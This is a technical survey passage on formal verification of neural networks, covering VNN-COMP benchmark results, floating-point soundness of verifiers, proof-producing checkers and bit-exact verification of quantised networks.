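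The 124 regular-track problems that α,β-CROWN left open all involve image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs that can vary at once. CIFAR-100 accounts for 71 of them, CORA for 27, TinyImageNet for 25, and MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor scenes, for one.

The regular track also includes properties that engineers in other fields want. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems for the aircraft-maintenance networks from Collins Aerospace. Some of these problems let 2 to 16 sensor readings vary by 5 to 40%, a much larger change than one step of colour in an image. Another 194 specifications bound the prediction error or require monotonicity in networks that index databases, estimate query sizes or choose the quality of a video stream. α,β-CROWN proved all 194, and NeuralSAT, the next best tool, proved 120.

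The extended track contains networks that predict how a power grid should run. Their specifications require the prediction to respect physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, to within a tolerance. Checking these limits involves sines and cosines, which the specification format can't express, so the designers built the check into the network as extra layers. α,β-CROWN settled 63 of these 69 problems.

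### Large networks with few free inputs

α,β-CROWN settled all of the problems on VGG-16 but only 62.5% of those on the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. Branch and bound slows down as the number of undecided neurons grows, and the parameter count doesn't determine that number.

In the smallest VGG-16 problems, only one pixel changes, so at most three colour values vary. The network's first layer applies 64 filters to every three-by-three patch of pixels, and one pixel lies in at most nine patches, so it can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest have fixed values, so the verifier has nothing to approximate there, although the effect spreads in later layers. In the largest problems, all 150,528 colour values may change at once. The difficulty then depends on the size of each change, which the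 benchmark's description does not give.

The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. One is a distance, and the other four are random numbers that control the scenery. The network generates a camera image of a road with a vehicle at the requested distance. The specification restricts the inputs to small ranges and requires the vehicle to appear at about the right distance. Nobody can write that requirement in terms of pixels, so the designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the image. In nine cases, α,β-CROWN proved that this estimate stays within range. If the second network misjudges distances, the image may be wrong even though the proof is valid.

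The same construction helps with controllers that use cameras. The LinearizeNN benchmark joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Instead of thousands of pixels, the combined network takes four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, six tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

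The way a designer encodes a network can also inflate its parameter count. One benchmark contains networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Their designer combined several parallel calculations into a single fully connected network so that more tools could read it, which left many of the weights at zero. Four tools that use bounds settled all 32 of the benchmark's problems.

A tiny input region makes verification easier, much as a small number of inputs does. The MetaRoom networks read 5,376 colour values, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems about how they respond when a camera moves or turns. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, whereas a robot's camera that shakes by a millimetre moves a hundred times further. The verifier is given each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, so the proof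 even covers combinations of pixels that no camera position would produce.

### Small networks that are hard to verify

The vision transformers in the competition are very small. One has two layers and cuts a 32-by-32 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and cuts it into 16. Both are hard to verify because of attention, the operation through which a transformer relates patches (or words) to each other. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. Suppose two factors both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x² and can't be negative, but a verifier that bounds the factors separately has to allow for −1. Attention also uses the softmax function, which turns scores into shares using exponentials and a division, each of which needs its own approximation. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of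 the 200 transformer problems, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

Some networks with a few thousand parameters are hard to verify even without attention. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, translates random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. The networks have between 100 and 35,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 100 problems, but PyRAT and nnenum each proved only 9 of the 50 true specifications. Both tools proved at least 13 specifications about the much larger VGG-16.

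The clearest evidence comes from a benchmark called Relusplitter, which keeps both the function and the property and changes only the way the network computes. Its designers take an existing problem and rewrite the network so that neurons that were always on or always off become undecided. One way to do this uses the identity from Bollig's first example. If a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU returns z. The formula

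ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also returns z, but it uses two neurons that can each be on or off. The network gives the same answer for every input as before. For the verifier, a case that needed no splitting may now need some. The starting problems come from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 problems in this set, and nnenum, which had settled all of the original ACAS Xu problems, settled 24.

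### How designers choose and simplify the problems

Most benchmarks leave out easy problems because they don't reveal differences between tools. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team first ran an attack on each image, with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, and discarded the images for which it found a counterexample. It then discarded the images for which a quick method similar to CROWN already proved robustness, and drew 100 problems per network from the rest.

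The resulting percentage measures the verifier's performance and is a poor measure of the network's robustness. If the quick method proves 700 of 1,000 images robust, the attack breaks 100, and the verifier proves 62.5% of the remaining 200, the network is provably robust at 825 images. The benchmark would give the same 62.5% score to a network that is provably robust at only 225 images, where the quick method proves 100, the attack breaks 700, and the verifier proves 125 of the remaining 200.

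Removing the images with known counterexamples also makes faulty verifiers harder to detect. If almost every specification in a set is true, a verifier that reports everything as proved will seldom be wrong. The transformer benchmark has this weakness, as its designers acknowledge. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the same team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify but deliberately kept some with counterexamples, around 18% of the CIFAR-100 set.

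Filtering makes the remaining problems harder, but the networks were also simplified to make verification easier. The transformers have fewer layers and attention heads than usual, and they use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the current values and divides by their spread. Both depend on the input, so the verifier has to approximate a division. Batch normalisation uses an average and a spread fixed during training, so afterwards it only multiplies by a constant and adds another, which a verifier handles exactly. The team also trained both transformers against attacks, and one of them partly on interval bounds. The two transformers classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

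Other benchmark designers made similar changes. A database index can use a tree of networks in which one network chooses the next, but most verifiers don't support such a choice, so one benchmark replaces the tree with a single larger network. An object-detection benchmark is based on YOLOv2, with a much smaller network in place of its main part. Its specification is also weaker than the word "detection" might suggest, because it holds if at least one box in the image still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of this benchmark's 72 specifications.

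Competitors also help design the test. The α,β-CROWN team contributed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. Other participants contributed benchmarks too, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. Teams may also adjust their tools to each benchmark. The schedule in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) left more than seven weeks between the deadline for new benchmarks and the deadline for finished tools. To limit the advantage, VNN-COMP asks designers for a program that generates the problems from a random seed, so teams know the type of problem but not the final selection. NeuralSAT's developers state that their tool came second without any tuning to individual benchmarks.

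Filtering lowers the percentages, while simplification, robust training and tuning raise them. Nobody has measured the net effect for networks built without verification in mind, so a figure like 95% is not a useful forecast for them.

### Verification on two GPUs

All VNN-COMP results come from machines with at most one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network across two A40 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Their largest network has 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and a single output. It has about 1.07 billion weights, almost eight times the number of parameters in VGG-16.

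The experiment behind this figure computed CROWN bounds and measured memory, but its results don't include a verdict on any specification. The network has only one hidden layer, so errors in the bounds have little opportunity to build up. It would also have fitted on one GPU, where the calculation needed 26.8 of the 48 gigabytes of memory.

The tests on competition networks produced only one verdict, a proof of a property of the larger CIFAR-100 network. α-CROWN found the same proof with the whole network on one GPU, and splitting the storage of the weights across GPUs slightly raised peak memory, from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes per GPU. The run on the smaller CIFAR-100 network stopped after five rounds and 130 subproblems, and the run on the two-layer vision transformer stopped after ten rounds and 78 subproblems. Neither run produced a proof or a counterexample, so they confirmed only that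 splitting leaves the bounds unchanged.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the weights of the larger CIFAR-100 network as 95 megabytes, but 3.8 million parameters, the upper figure in the competition's table, would take up only about 15 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Neither document explains the difference.

In early runs, the split version seemed to need 27 times less memory during branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to two settings that were active only in the single-GPU version, which meant the two versions processed different numbers of subproblems. When they added an option that forces both to do the same work, the advantage disappeared. So far, splitting has allowed wider networks in calculations that use bounds alone, but it hasn't led to a proof that would have been impossible on one GPU.

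### Proofs about controllers

The controller networks are the smallest in the table, but their specifications are the broadest. A robustness proof covers inputs close to one image, while a proof about a controller should hold for every state the machine can be in, for as long as it runs.

A Lyapunov function allows such a proof without following the system through time. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V, the system keeps approaching the target and can never leave a region of the form V(x) < c once inside. For example, suppose the state is a single number x, the controller computes f(x) = −0.5x, and the next state is x + f(x) = 0.5x. Then each step halves V(x) = |x| from any starting point. A verifier only has to check a single step for all states, which is the kind of property it can prove.

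The LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies the idea to a drone that moves in two dimensions. It combines the controller, the Lyapunov function V and a model of the drone's motion into one network with six inputs. Each problem covers a ring of states in which V lies between two limits. α,β-CROWN, the only tool with results on this benchmark, proved 68 of the 80 specifications and found violations in the other 12. The model of the drone is a small ReLU network that approximates the equations of motion, because the real equations contain sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and whether the drone is stable also depends on how closely the approximation matches the drone's real motion.

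Cersyve uses safety certificates, which mark a set of states as safe. Throughout a bounded state space, every state in the set must satisfy the safety constraint, and a system in the set must still be in it after the next step. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe for any number of steps. The control tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Even so, NeuralSAT proved only four of the six specifications that α,β-CROWN proved, and PyRAT proved two.

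Many controllers come without a certificate. For these, a verifier can follow the set of possible states step by step, which is the usual meaning of closed-loop verification, but small errors in the bounds build up quickly. In the example above, suppose x starts between −1 and 1, so the controller's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that treats x and f(x) as independent adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, while the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps the state is within 0.001 of the target, but the calculated range extends to about 58 on either side. Tools such as CORA and NNV avoid much of this error by using shapes that record how the state and the controller's output depend on each other.

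ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for the verification of systems that change over time, has a category for neural network controllers. Four tools competed on 12 problems in that category in 2026, down from five tools in 2025. VNN-COMP, which covers networks on their own, had thirteen tools the same summer. Far fewer teams therefore work on verifying a controller together with the system it controls than on verifying single networks. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), participants submit each tool in a container with everything it needs to run, and an automated system runs all of them on the same hardware. This makes it easier for other researchers to repeat a calculation, but repeating it doesn't test whether the equations for the car or aircraft match the real machine.

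## When can a verdict of "proved" be wrong about the deployed network?

A verdict of "proved" can be wrong about a deployed network for two reasons. The proof may contain a mistake, so the property may be false even for the real-valued model f. Or the proof may be correct for f, but the deployed program r rounds its numbers and violates the property. An independent check of the proof can catch the first problem but not the second. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs always hold for f, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce.

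### Mistakes about the real-valued model

Most verifiers calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double. Suppose a verifier kept only three digits and had to prove that an output never exceeds 1.50. If the output can reach 1.504, the verifier might round this upper bound to 1.50 and wrongly return "proved". The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The bound then becomes 1.51, and the verifier returns "unknown".

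PyRAT rounds outwards only when it runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). Tsao and Talbot report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper, that its GPU version runs on PyTorch, a software library that doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding. The PyRAT team entered VNN-COMP on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

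General-purpose solvers also make rounding errors. Tsao and Talbot used Gurobi, a commercial solver that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use for some problems, to solve a set of equations in six unknown angles. They compared its answer with that of IBEX, a solver that returns small ranges guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six angles lay outside the matching range, by one to three units in the fourteenth decimal place. An error that small could change a verdict only if a bound lay almost exactly on the limit, and the sines and cosines in these equations probably made the error larger.

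Stronger evidence comes from a network that Zombori and colleagues built in 2021 to provoke rounding errors inside verifiers. When Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on it, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation, gave wrong proofs. GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ and the double-precision version of β-CROWN did not.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks therefore consist of problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else. The chosen points need to be hard to find because many verifiers attack the network before they try to prove anything. If the attack finds a counterexample, the code that constructs proofs never runs, and its bugs go unnoticed. The benchmark's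 206 planted counterexamples revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the SMT-based verifier Marabou.

In SAT ReLU, the designer knows in advance whether each encoded formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 problems correctly at VNN-COMP 2025. Tsao and Talbot reran nine of them with attacks switched off and a five-minute limit for each. α,β-CROWN then reported two false specifications as proved on a CPU, and one of those two on a GPU. PyRAT reported both as proved on a GPU. On a CPU with outward rounding, it reported neither as proved, but it settled only one of the nine problems in time.

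SAT ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding. The network's second output is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, and a counterexample must keep it at or below zero. A calculated lower bound that is even slightly too high therefore rules out a real counterexample. Tsao and Talbot call their results preliminary and did not trace the wrong verdicts to a particular step, so some may come from bugs unrelated to rounding. Their own solver, JET, made no mistakes, but it settled only two problems, both by finding counterexamples, so the test provides no evidence about its proofs.

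### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers now produce a proof that a separate program can check. Verifiers are usually too complex to be verified themselves, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, but a checker can be small enough to verify.

The two-ReLU network with output y = |x| shows what such a proof contains. The claim was that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. The proof has two branches, one for x ≥ 0 and one for x ≤ 0. In the first branch, a counterexample would have to satisfy

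y = x, x ≤ 1, y > 1.5.

Adding the first two conditions gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The verifier records which conditions to add and what to multiply each one by, in this case 1 and 1. In the second branch, it does the same with y = −x and −x ≤ 1. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Because the multipliers are recorded, the checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case, carry out the additions and make sure that each branch ends in a contradiction.

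*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this method to Marabou. If rounding leads Marabou to report a false property as proved, the check fails at the end of a branch and the user receives a warning. The original checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so users had to trust its calculations instead. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the new checker correct. Checking is slower as a result, but the version in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) let users regain speed by using unverified data structures or accepting parts of a proof unchecked.

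Producing the proof also takes substantial computing resources. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes existing proofs as extremely large, because the verifier typically records many intermediate conclusions. The paper's best method shortens proofs by 37 to 82% on average and reduces checking time by 30 to 88%. In the worst case, each undecided ReLU doubles the size of the proof, so an 82% reduction allows only two or three more undecided ReLUs at the same proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the verifier must also switch off any optimisation that the proof system doesn't support. It proposes constructing the proof for a simplified network and linking it to the original, a method still in development.

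Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal of requiring proofs at VNN-COMP depends on this research. They also cite a 2025 paper on generating and checking proofs, written by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, and Matthew Dwyer.

### Why precision and order matter

Even a correctly checked proof is usually about f. The deployed network can give a different answer because floating-point numbers have gaps between them.

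A single-precision number keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 is therefore rounded back to 2²⁴, and

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

gives 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so the same calculation gives the correct answer, 1. A proof that assumes one precision may therefore fail for a program that uses another.

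The same problem occurs in double precision at 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in the first step. The same sum reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1 because the two large numbers cancel first.

Few networks add numbers of such different sizes, but smaller errors of the same kind occur throughout an ordinary network. Each neuron may add hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. The developer usually doesn't choose this order.

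### Why bounding the exact value is not enough

Outward rounding allows for an error at every step, but Szász and colleagues show why it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in that order. No step needs rounding, so it obtains the range [1, 1], which contains the exact value of f. But a deployed program that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0, which is outside the range.

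If the verifier followed the program's order of operations, it would bound 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, the nearest numbers it can represent. Subtracting 2⁵³ gives the range [0, 2], which contains both answers.

The paper proves more generally that if a verifier adds the numbers in the order that produces the lowest floating-point result, its lower bound holds for every other order, and likewise for the highest result and the upper bound. But if the program may use any order, some sums have an order that gives the verifier a range too narrow to contain every possible result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find the order with the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it. Using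 exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it gives more accurate bounds on f but no information about r.

Someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this gap to hide faulty behaviour from a verifier. To test this, Szász and colleagues inserted hidden faults into a classifier of handwritten digits. One fault depended on the numerical precision of the deployment, and three depended on the order in which numbers were summed. They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of these images as robust.

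| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

No verifier detected all four faults. Szász and colleagues say that DeepPoly and the three others succeeded on the harder order test partly by luck, because these tools may compute wider ranges or add in a different order. On a GPU, with the same library and weights, the network with the easiest order fault classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

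However, the hardest fault never appeared in any of the eight environments where the researchers ran it. A verifier's developer could object that a proof needn't cover an order of operations that no program uses. Szász and colleagues reply that it is very hard to list the orders a program might use in a complex environment, so a verifier should be prepared for all of them. They don't offer a practically sound verifier themselves, and they expect that one would have to rely on strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations.

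### One counterexample, two machines

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers noticed for the first time that the answer could depend on the machine, which is why they scored the results twice. With a tolerance of one millionth (10⁻⁶), the number of results counted as incorrect in the regular track rose from 62 to 495:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
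|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tools' answers were the same in both cases. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and each one could turn another tool's "unsat" into an error. The extra errors for CORA and NeuralSAT match their false proofs on SoundnessBench, so the tolerance probably exposed real mistakes. NNV's errors on CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the right answers in advance, and a network may satisfy the exact specification but violate the slightly stricter one that the tolerance creates.

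Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed version of the software on a CPU, and check the output. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts against tools that answered "unsat". If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but other tools lose none. The organisers acknowledge that verdicts are now reproducible but still depend on the software, because the reference program rounds too.

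### Margins that absorb rounding

The simplest defence is to prove more than the specification requires. If rounding can change an output by at most E, a proof that f stays more than E inside its limit also shows that r stays within the limit. For example, Bollig's network g had to stay below 12 for inputs between 5 and 10, and its true maximum there is 10.02. In single precision, rounding changes its output by less than a ten-thousandth, so the property also holds for the program. It is hard to find an E that holds for every input in the region and is still small enough to be useful.

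Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a method of proving local robustness that bounds how fast the network's scores can change. The margin m(x) is the gap between the score of the winning class and that of a competitor. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If

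m(x) > L·ε

for every competitor, no input within ε of x can change the class, at least in exact arithmetic. Distance here means ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists of numbers.

L is usually larger than necessary, which gives the method some slack, and Murray first asked whether that slack absorbs rounding errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had shown in 2021 that rounding can lead complete verifiers to issue false certificates, but complete verifiers have no such slack. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. He still found false certificates for all three of its image classifiers when they ran in single precision, though the distances were tiny, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

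Murray searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would contradict a certificate at the distances the certifier's developers had used, from 0.141 to 0.3. He found none for the normally trained networks. He concludes that the exact-arithmetic certificates are sound in practice for these networks and images, but only because rounding errors happen to be tiny, which the certifier never checks. He did find false certificates at those distances for deliberately altered versions of the networks.

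Murray's solution adds the missing check. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so no Lipschitz constant exists for the deployed network. The proof therefore uses L only for the real-valued model and allows for rounding separately. Let m̂ be the margin that the program computes, E₁ a limit on its rounding error at x, and E₂ a limit on its rounding error at any input within ε of x. For every such input x′,

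m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − L·ε − E₂.

If the last expression is positive for every competitor, the program gives x′ the same class as x. Suppose L·ε is 1.2 and the two rounding limits add up to 0.11. An image with a margin of 2 passes both checks, but one with a margin of 1.25 passes only the exact-arithmetic check, because the new check requires a margin above 1.31.

The rounding limits come from a calculation that runs through the network layer by layer:

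D₀ = 0, Dₖ = αₖ·Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

Dₖ is an upper bound on the error after layer k, αₖ is the most that the layer can magnify incoming error, and βₖ is the new rounding error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.001, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three. The formula for βₖ holds for any order of addition, which addresses the problem that Szász and colleagues raised. The precision must still be known, and a certificate has to state it.

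The theorem also requires the program to round to the nearest representable number in the standard way, and a separate check to show that no value becomes too large to represent. The network must consist of ordinary layers with functions such as ReLU that cause no rounding of their own, which excludes the sigmoid and tanh. The theorem doesn't yet cover hardware-specific routines that combine several operations. In the experiments, the networks ran step by step on a CPU instead of in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because TensorFlow treats very small numbers differently.

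The next table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measured differences to tighten the rounding limits.

| Task | Distance ε | Exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding, after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
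| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, particle physics data | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Allowing for rounding makes little difference except on CIFAR-10. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10. Photographs have more and larger input values, which raise the limit on rounding error, and the certified distance is smaller. That distance, 0.141, is also small by VNN-COMP standards. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 1/255, as the competition's image benchmarks may allow, moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.217.

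The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to a few minutes per network. It lost no certificates to rounding in double precision, but it could not certify any input in 16-bit floating point. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so a bug could still produce a wrong certificate.

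Murray also describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, but both missed two of the four faults in the tests by Szász and colleagues. These findings are compatible only if the soundness claim is limited to programs whose precision and order of operations match the verifier's assumptions.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Another solution is to change the program's arithmetic. In floating point, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A fixed-point program that counts in hundredths adds 10, 20 and 30 and gets 60 in any order. Its additions are exact as long as the result fits in the available digits, so parallel hardware can reorder them without changing the sum.

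Fixed-point multiplication still requires rounding, but Szász and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lohar and colleagues that limits this error, and they see fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification. The developer has to reserve enough digits for the largest value any sum can reach, to avoid overflow. Converting the weights to fixed point also changes them slightly, so a proof about the original network applies to the converted one only if its margin is larger than the total conversion and rounding error. Otherwise, the integer program needs a new proof.

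## How far does bit-exact verification reach?

A new proof for the integer program has to follow its arithmetic exactly, including the steps that discard digits. Integer networks are common. TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for phones and embedded devices, supports them, and Tesla designed its Autopilot computer to run networks with 8-bit numbers.

### What a quantised layer computes

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe a layer in three steps. Every input x, weight w and constant b is an integer, and each neuron computes

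s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

t = ⌊s / 2ᵏ⌋,

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, t)).

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The program divides by 2ᵏ and rounds down by shifting the number k places to the right, which drops its last k binary digits. The final step clips the result to the range that N bits can hold, from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 6 and −2, the constant 3, k = 2 and N = 3. For the inputs 3 and 5, the sum is 18 − 10 + 3 = 11, or 1011 in binary. Dropping the last two digits leaves binary 10, which is 2. Since 2 lies between 0 and 7, the neuron returns 2, whereas exact division by 4 would give 2.75.

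Implementations differ in when they add the constant and how they round. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, add the constant after the shift. They define rounding as truncation towards zero, but the shift in their solver formula rounds down. The two rules agree for positive numbers, but −5/2 becomes −2 under truncation and −3 under the shift. A proof is bit-exact only for hardware that follows the same rule as the formula.

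### How rounding changes a verdict

A network with two layers of one neuron each could halve its input in the first layer and double the result in the second. In exact arithmetic, this network returns its input, so 5 becomes 2 × (5/2) = 5. For the same input, the quantised network returns 2 × ⌊5/2⌋ = 4.

Verifying the real-valued model can give the wrong verdict on the quantised network in either direction. For example, if the possible inputs are 5, 6 and 7, the quantised network returns 4, 6 and 6. The specification "the output is at least 5" is then true of the real-valued model but false of the quantised network. The quantised network does satisfy "the output is at most 6", which is false of the real-valued model because it returns 7 for input 7.

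Each number format needs its own proof, because a network that meets a specification at one precision can violate it at a higher one. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of rounding 5/16 to the nearest available number. With one binary digit after the point the result is 1/2, with two digits it is 1/4, and with three it is 3/8 (ties round up). If the specification requires a value below 0.35, the exact number and the two-digit version satisfy it, but the one-digit and three-digit versions don't. Similarly, in the classifiers they trained, some images were robust in the 7-bit network but open to attack in the 9-bit and 10-bit versions.

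### Why a staircase is hard for linear programming

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and once the piece that applies is fixed, a verifier can replace the neuron with a linear formula. The quantised version is a staircase with 2ᴺ levels, where N is the number of bits. Its output rises by one each time the sum grows by 2ᵏ, until it reaches the upper limit.

A verifier that fixes the exact level of each neuron has far more cases to consider than one that only fixes whether each ReLU is on or off. Ten undecided ReLUs have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off patterns, while ten 6-bit neurons, each with 64 possible levels, have up to 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations.

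Linear bounds remain possible, because rounding down loses less than one:

s/2ᵏ − 1 < t ≤ s/2ᵏ.

These two lines enclose the staircase, but the gap between them is one step, and later layers multiply that gap by their weights. A step is a thousandth of a neuron's range in a 10-bit network, so the imprecision may not matter, but it is a fifteenth of the range in a 4-bit network. For the two-layer network and the input 5, the lines bound the first neuron's value above 1.5 and at most 2.5. The output could then be anything above 3 and at most 5, which isn't enough to decide whether it is at least 5.

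### Translating the network into logic

Logical solvers have the opposite strengths. Rounding down is easy for them because the formula omits the last few bits, but long sums of products are hard.

The simplest case is a binarised network, in which every weight and every hidden value is +1 or −1. A neuron returns +1 if its sum reaches a threshold, which amounts to counting how many inputs agree with their weights. Suppose three inputs a, b and c have the weights +1, +1 and −1, and the threshold is zero. The neuron returns +1 when at least two of "a", "b" and "not c" are true:

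(a or b) and (a or not c) and (b or not c).

A SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy such a formula, can then search for a counterexample. Nina Narodytska and colleagues used this approach, as did Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues in 2018. Cheng's group also reused parts of the calculation across neurons that count some of the same inputs. Henzinger and colleagues say that SAT encodings handled binarised networks of decent size, but that such networks are not very common in practice.

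For networks with several bits per number, Giacobbe and colleagues used an SMT solver for bit-vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed length. The solver can break every addition and multiplication into logic gates and pass the result to a SAT solver. They describe their method as the first complete one for such networks.

Bit-exact verification worked only after Giacobbe and colleagues rearranged the network's sums. A neuron that reads a 784-pixel image adds up 784 products. In the usual order, this takes a chain of 783 additions, each dependent on the one before. Giacobbe and colleagues split the sum in half repeatedly, so that no product passes through more than ten additions. Rearranging an integer sum this way doesn't change its result. On a 6-bit network, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image with the chain and 18 minutes with the balanced sum. With the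 chain, it ran out of time on every larger format. Three other solvers failed on the 6-bit network with either arrangement.

The network classified handwritten digits and had 96 hidden neurons. The usual count of 890 neurons also includes the 784 input pixels and 10 outputs. Giacobbe and colleagues checked whether a change of one or two grey levels per pixel could lead to a wrong class, and compared their results with those of a complete verifier for the real-valued model. The comparison covers the 244 of 300 images on which every run finished within 16 hours.

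| Bits | Median time per image | Accuracy on unaltered images | Real-valued model robust, quantised network not | Quantised network robust, real-valued model not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

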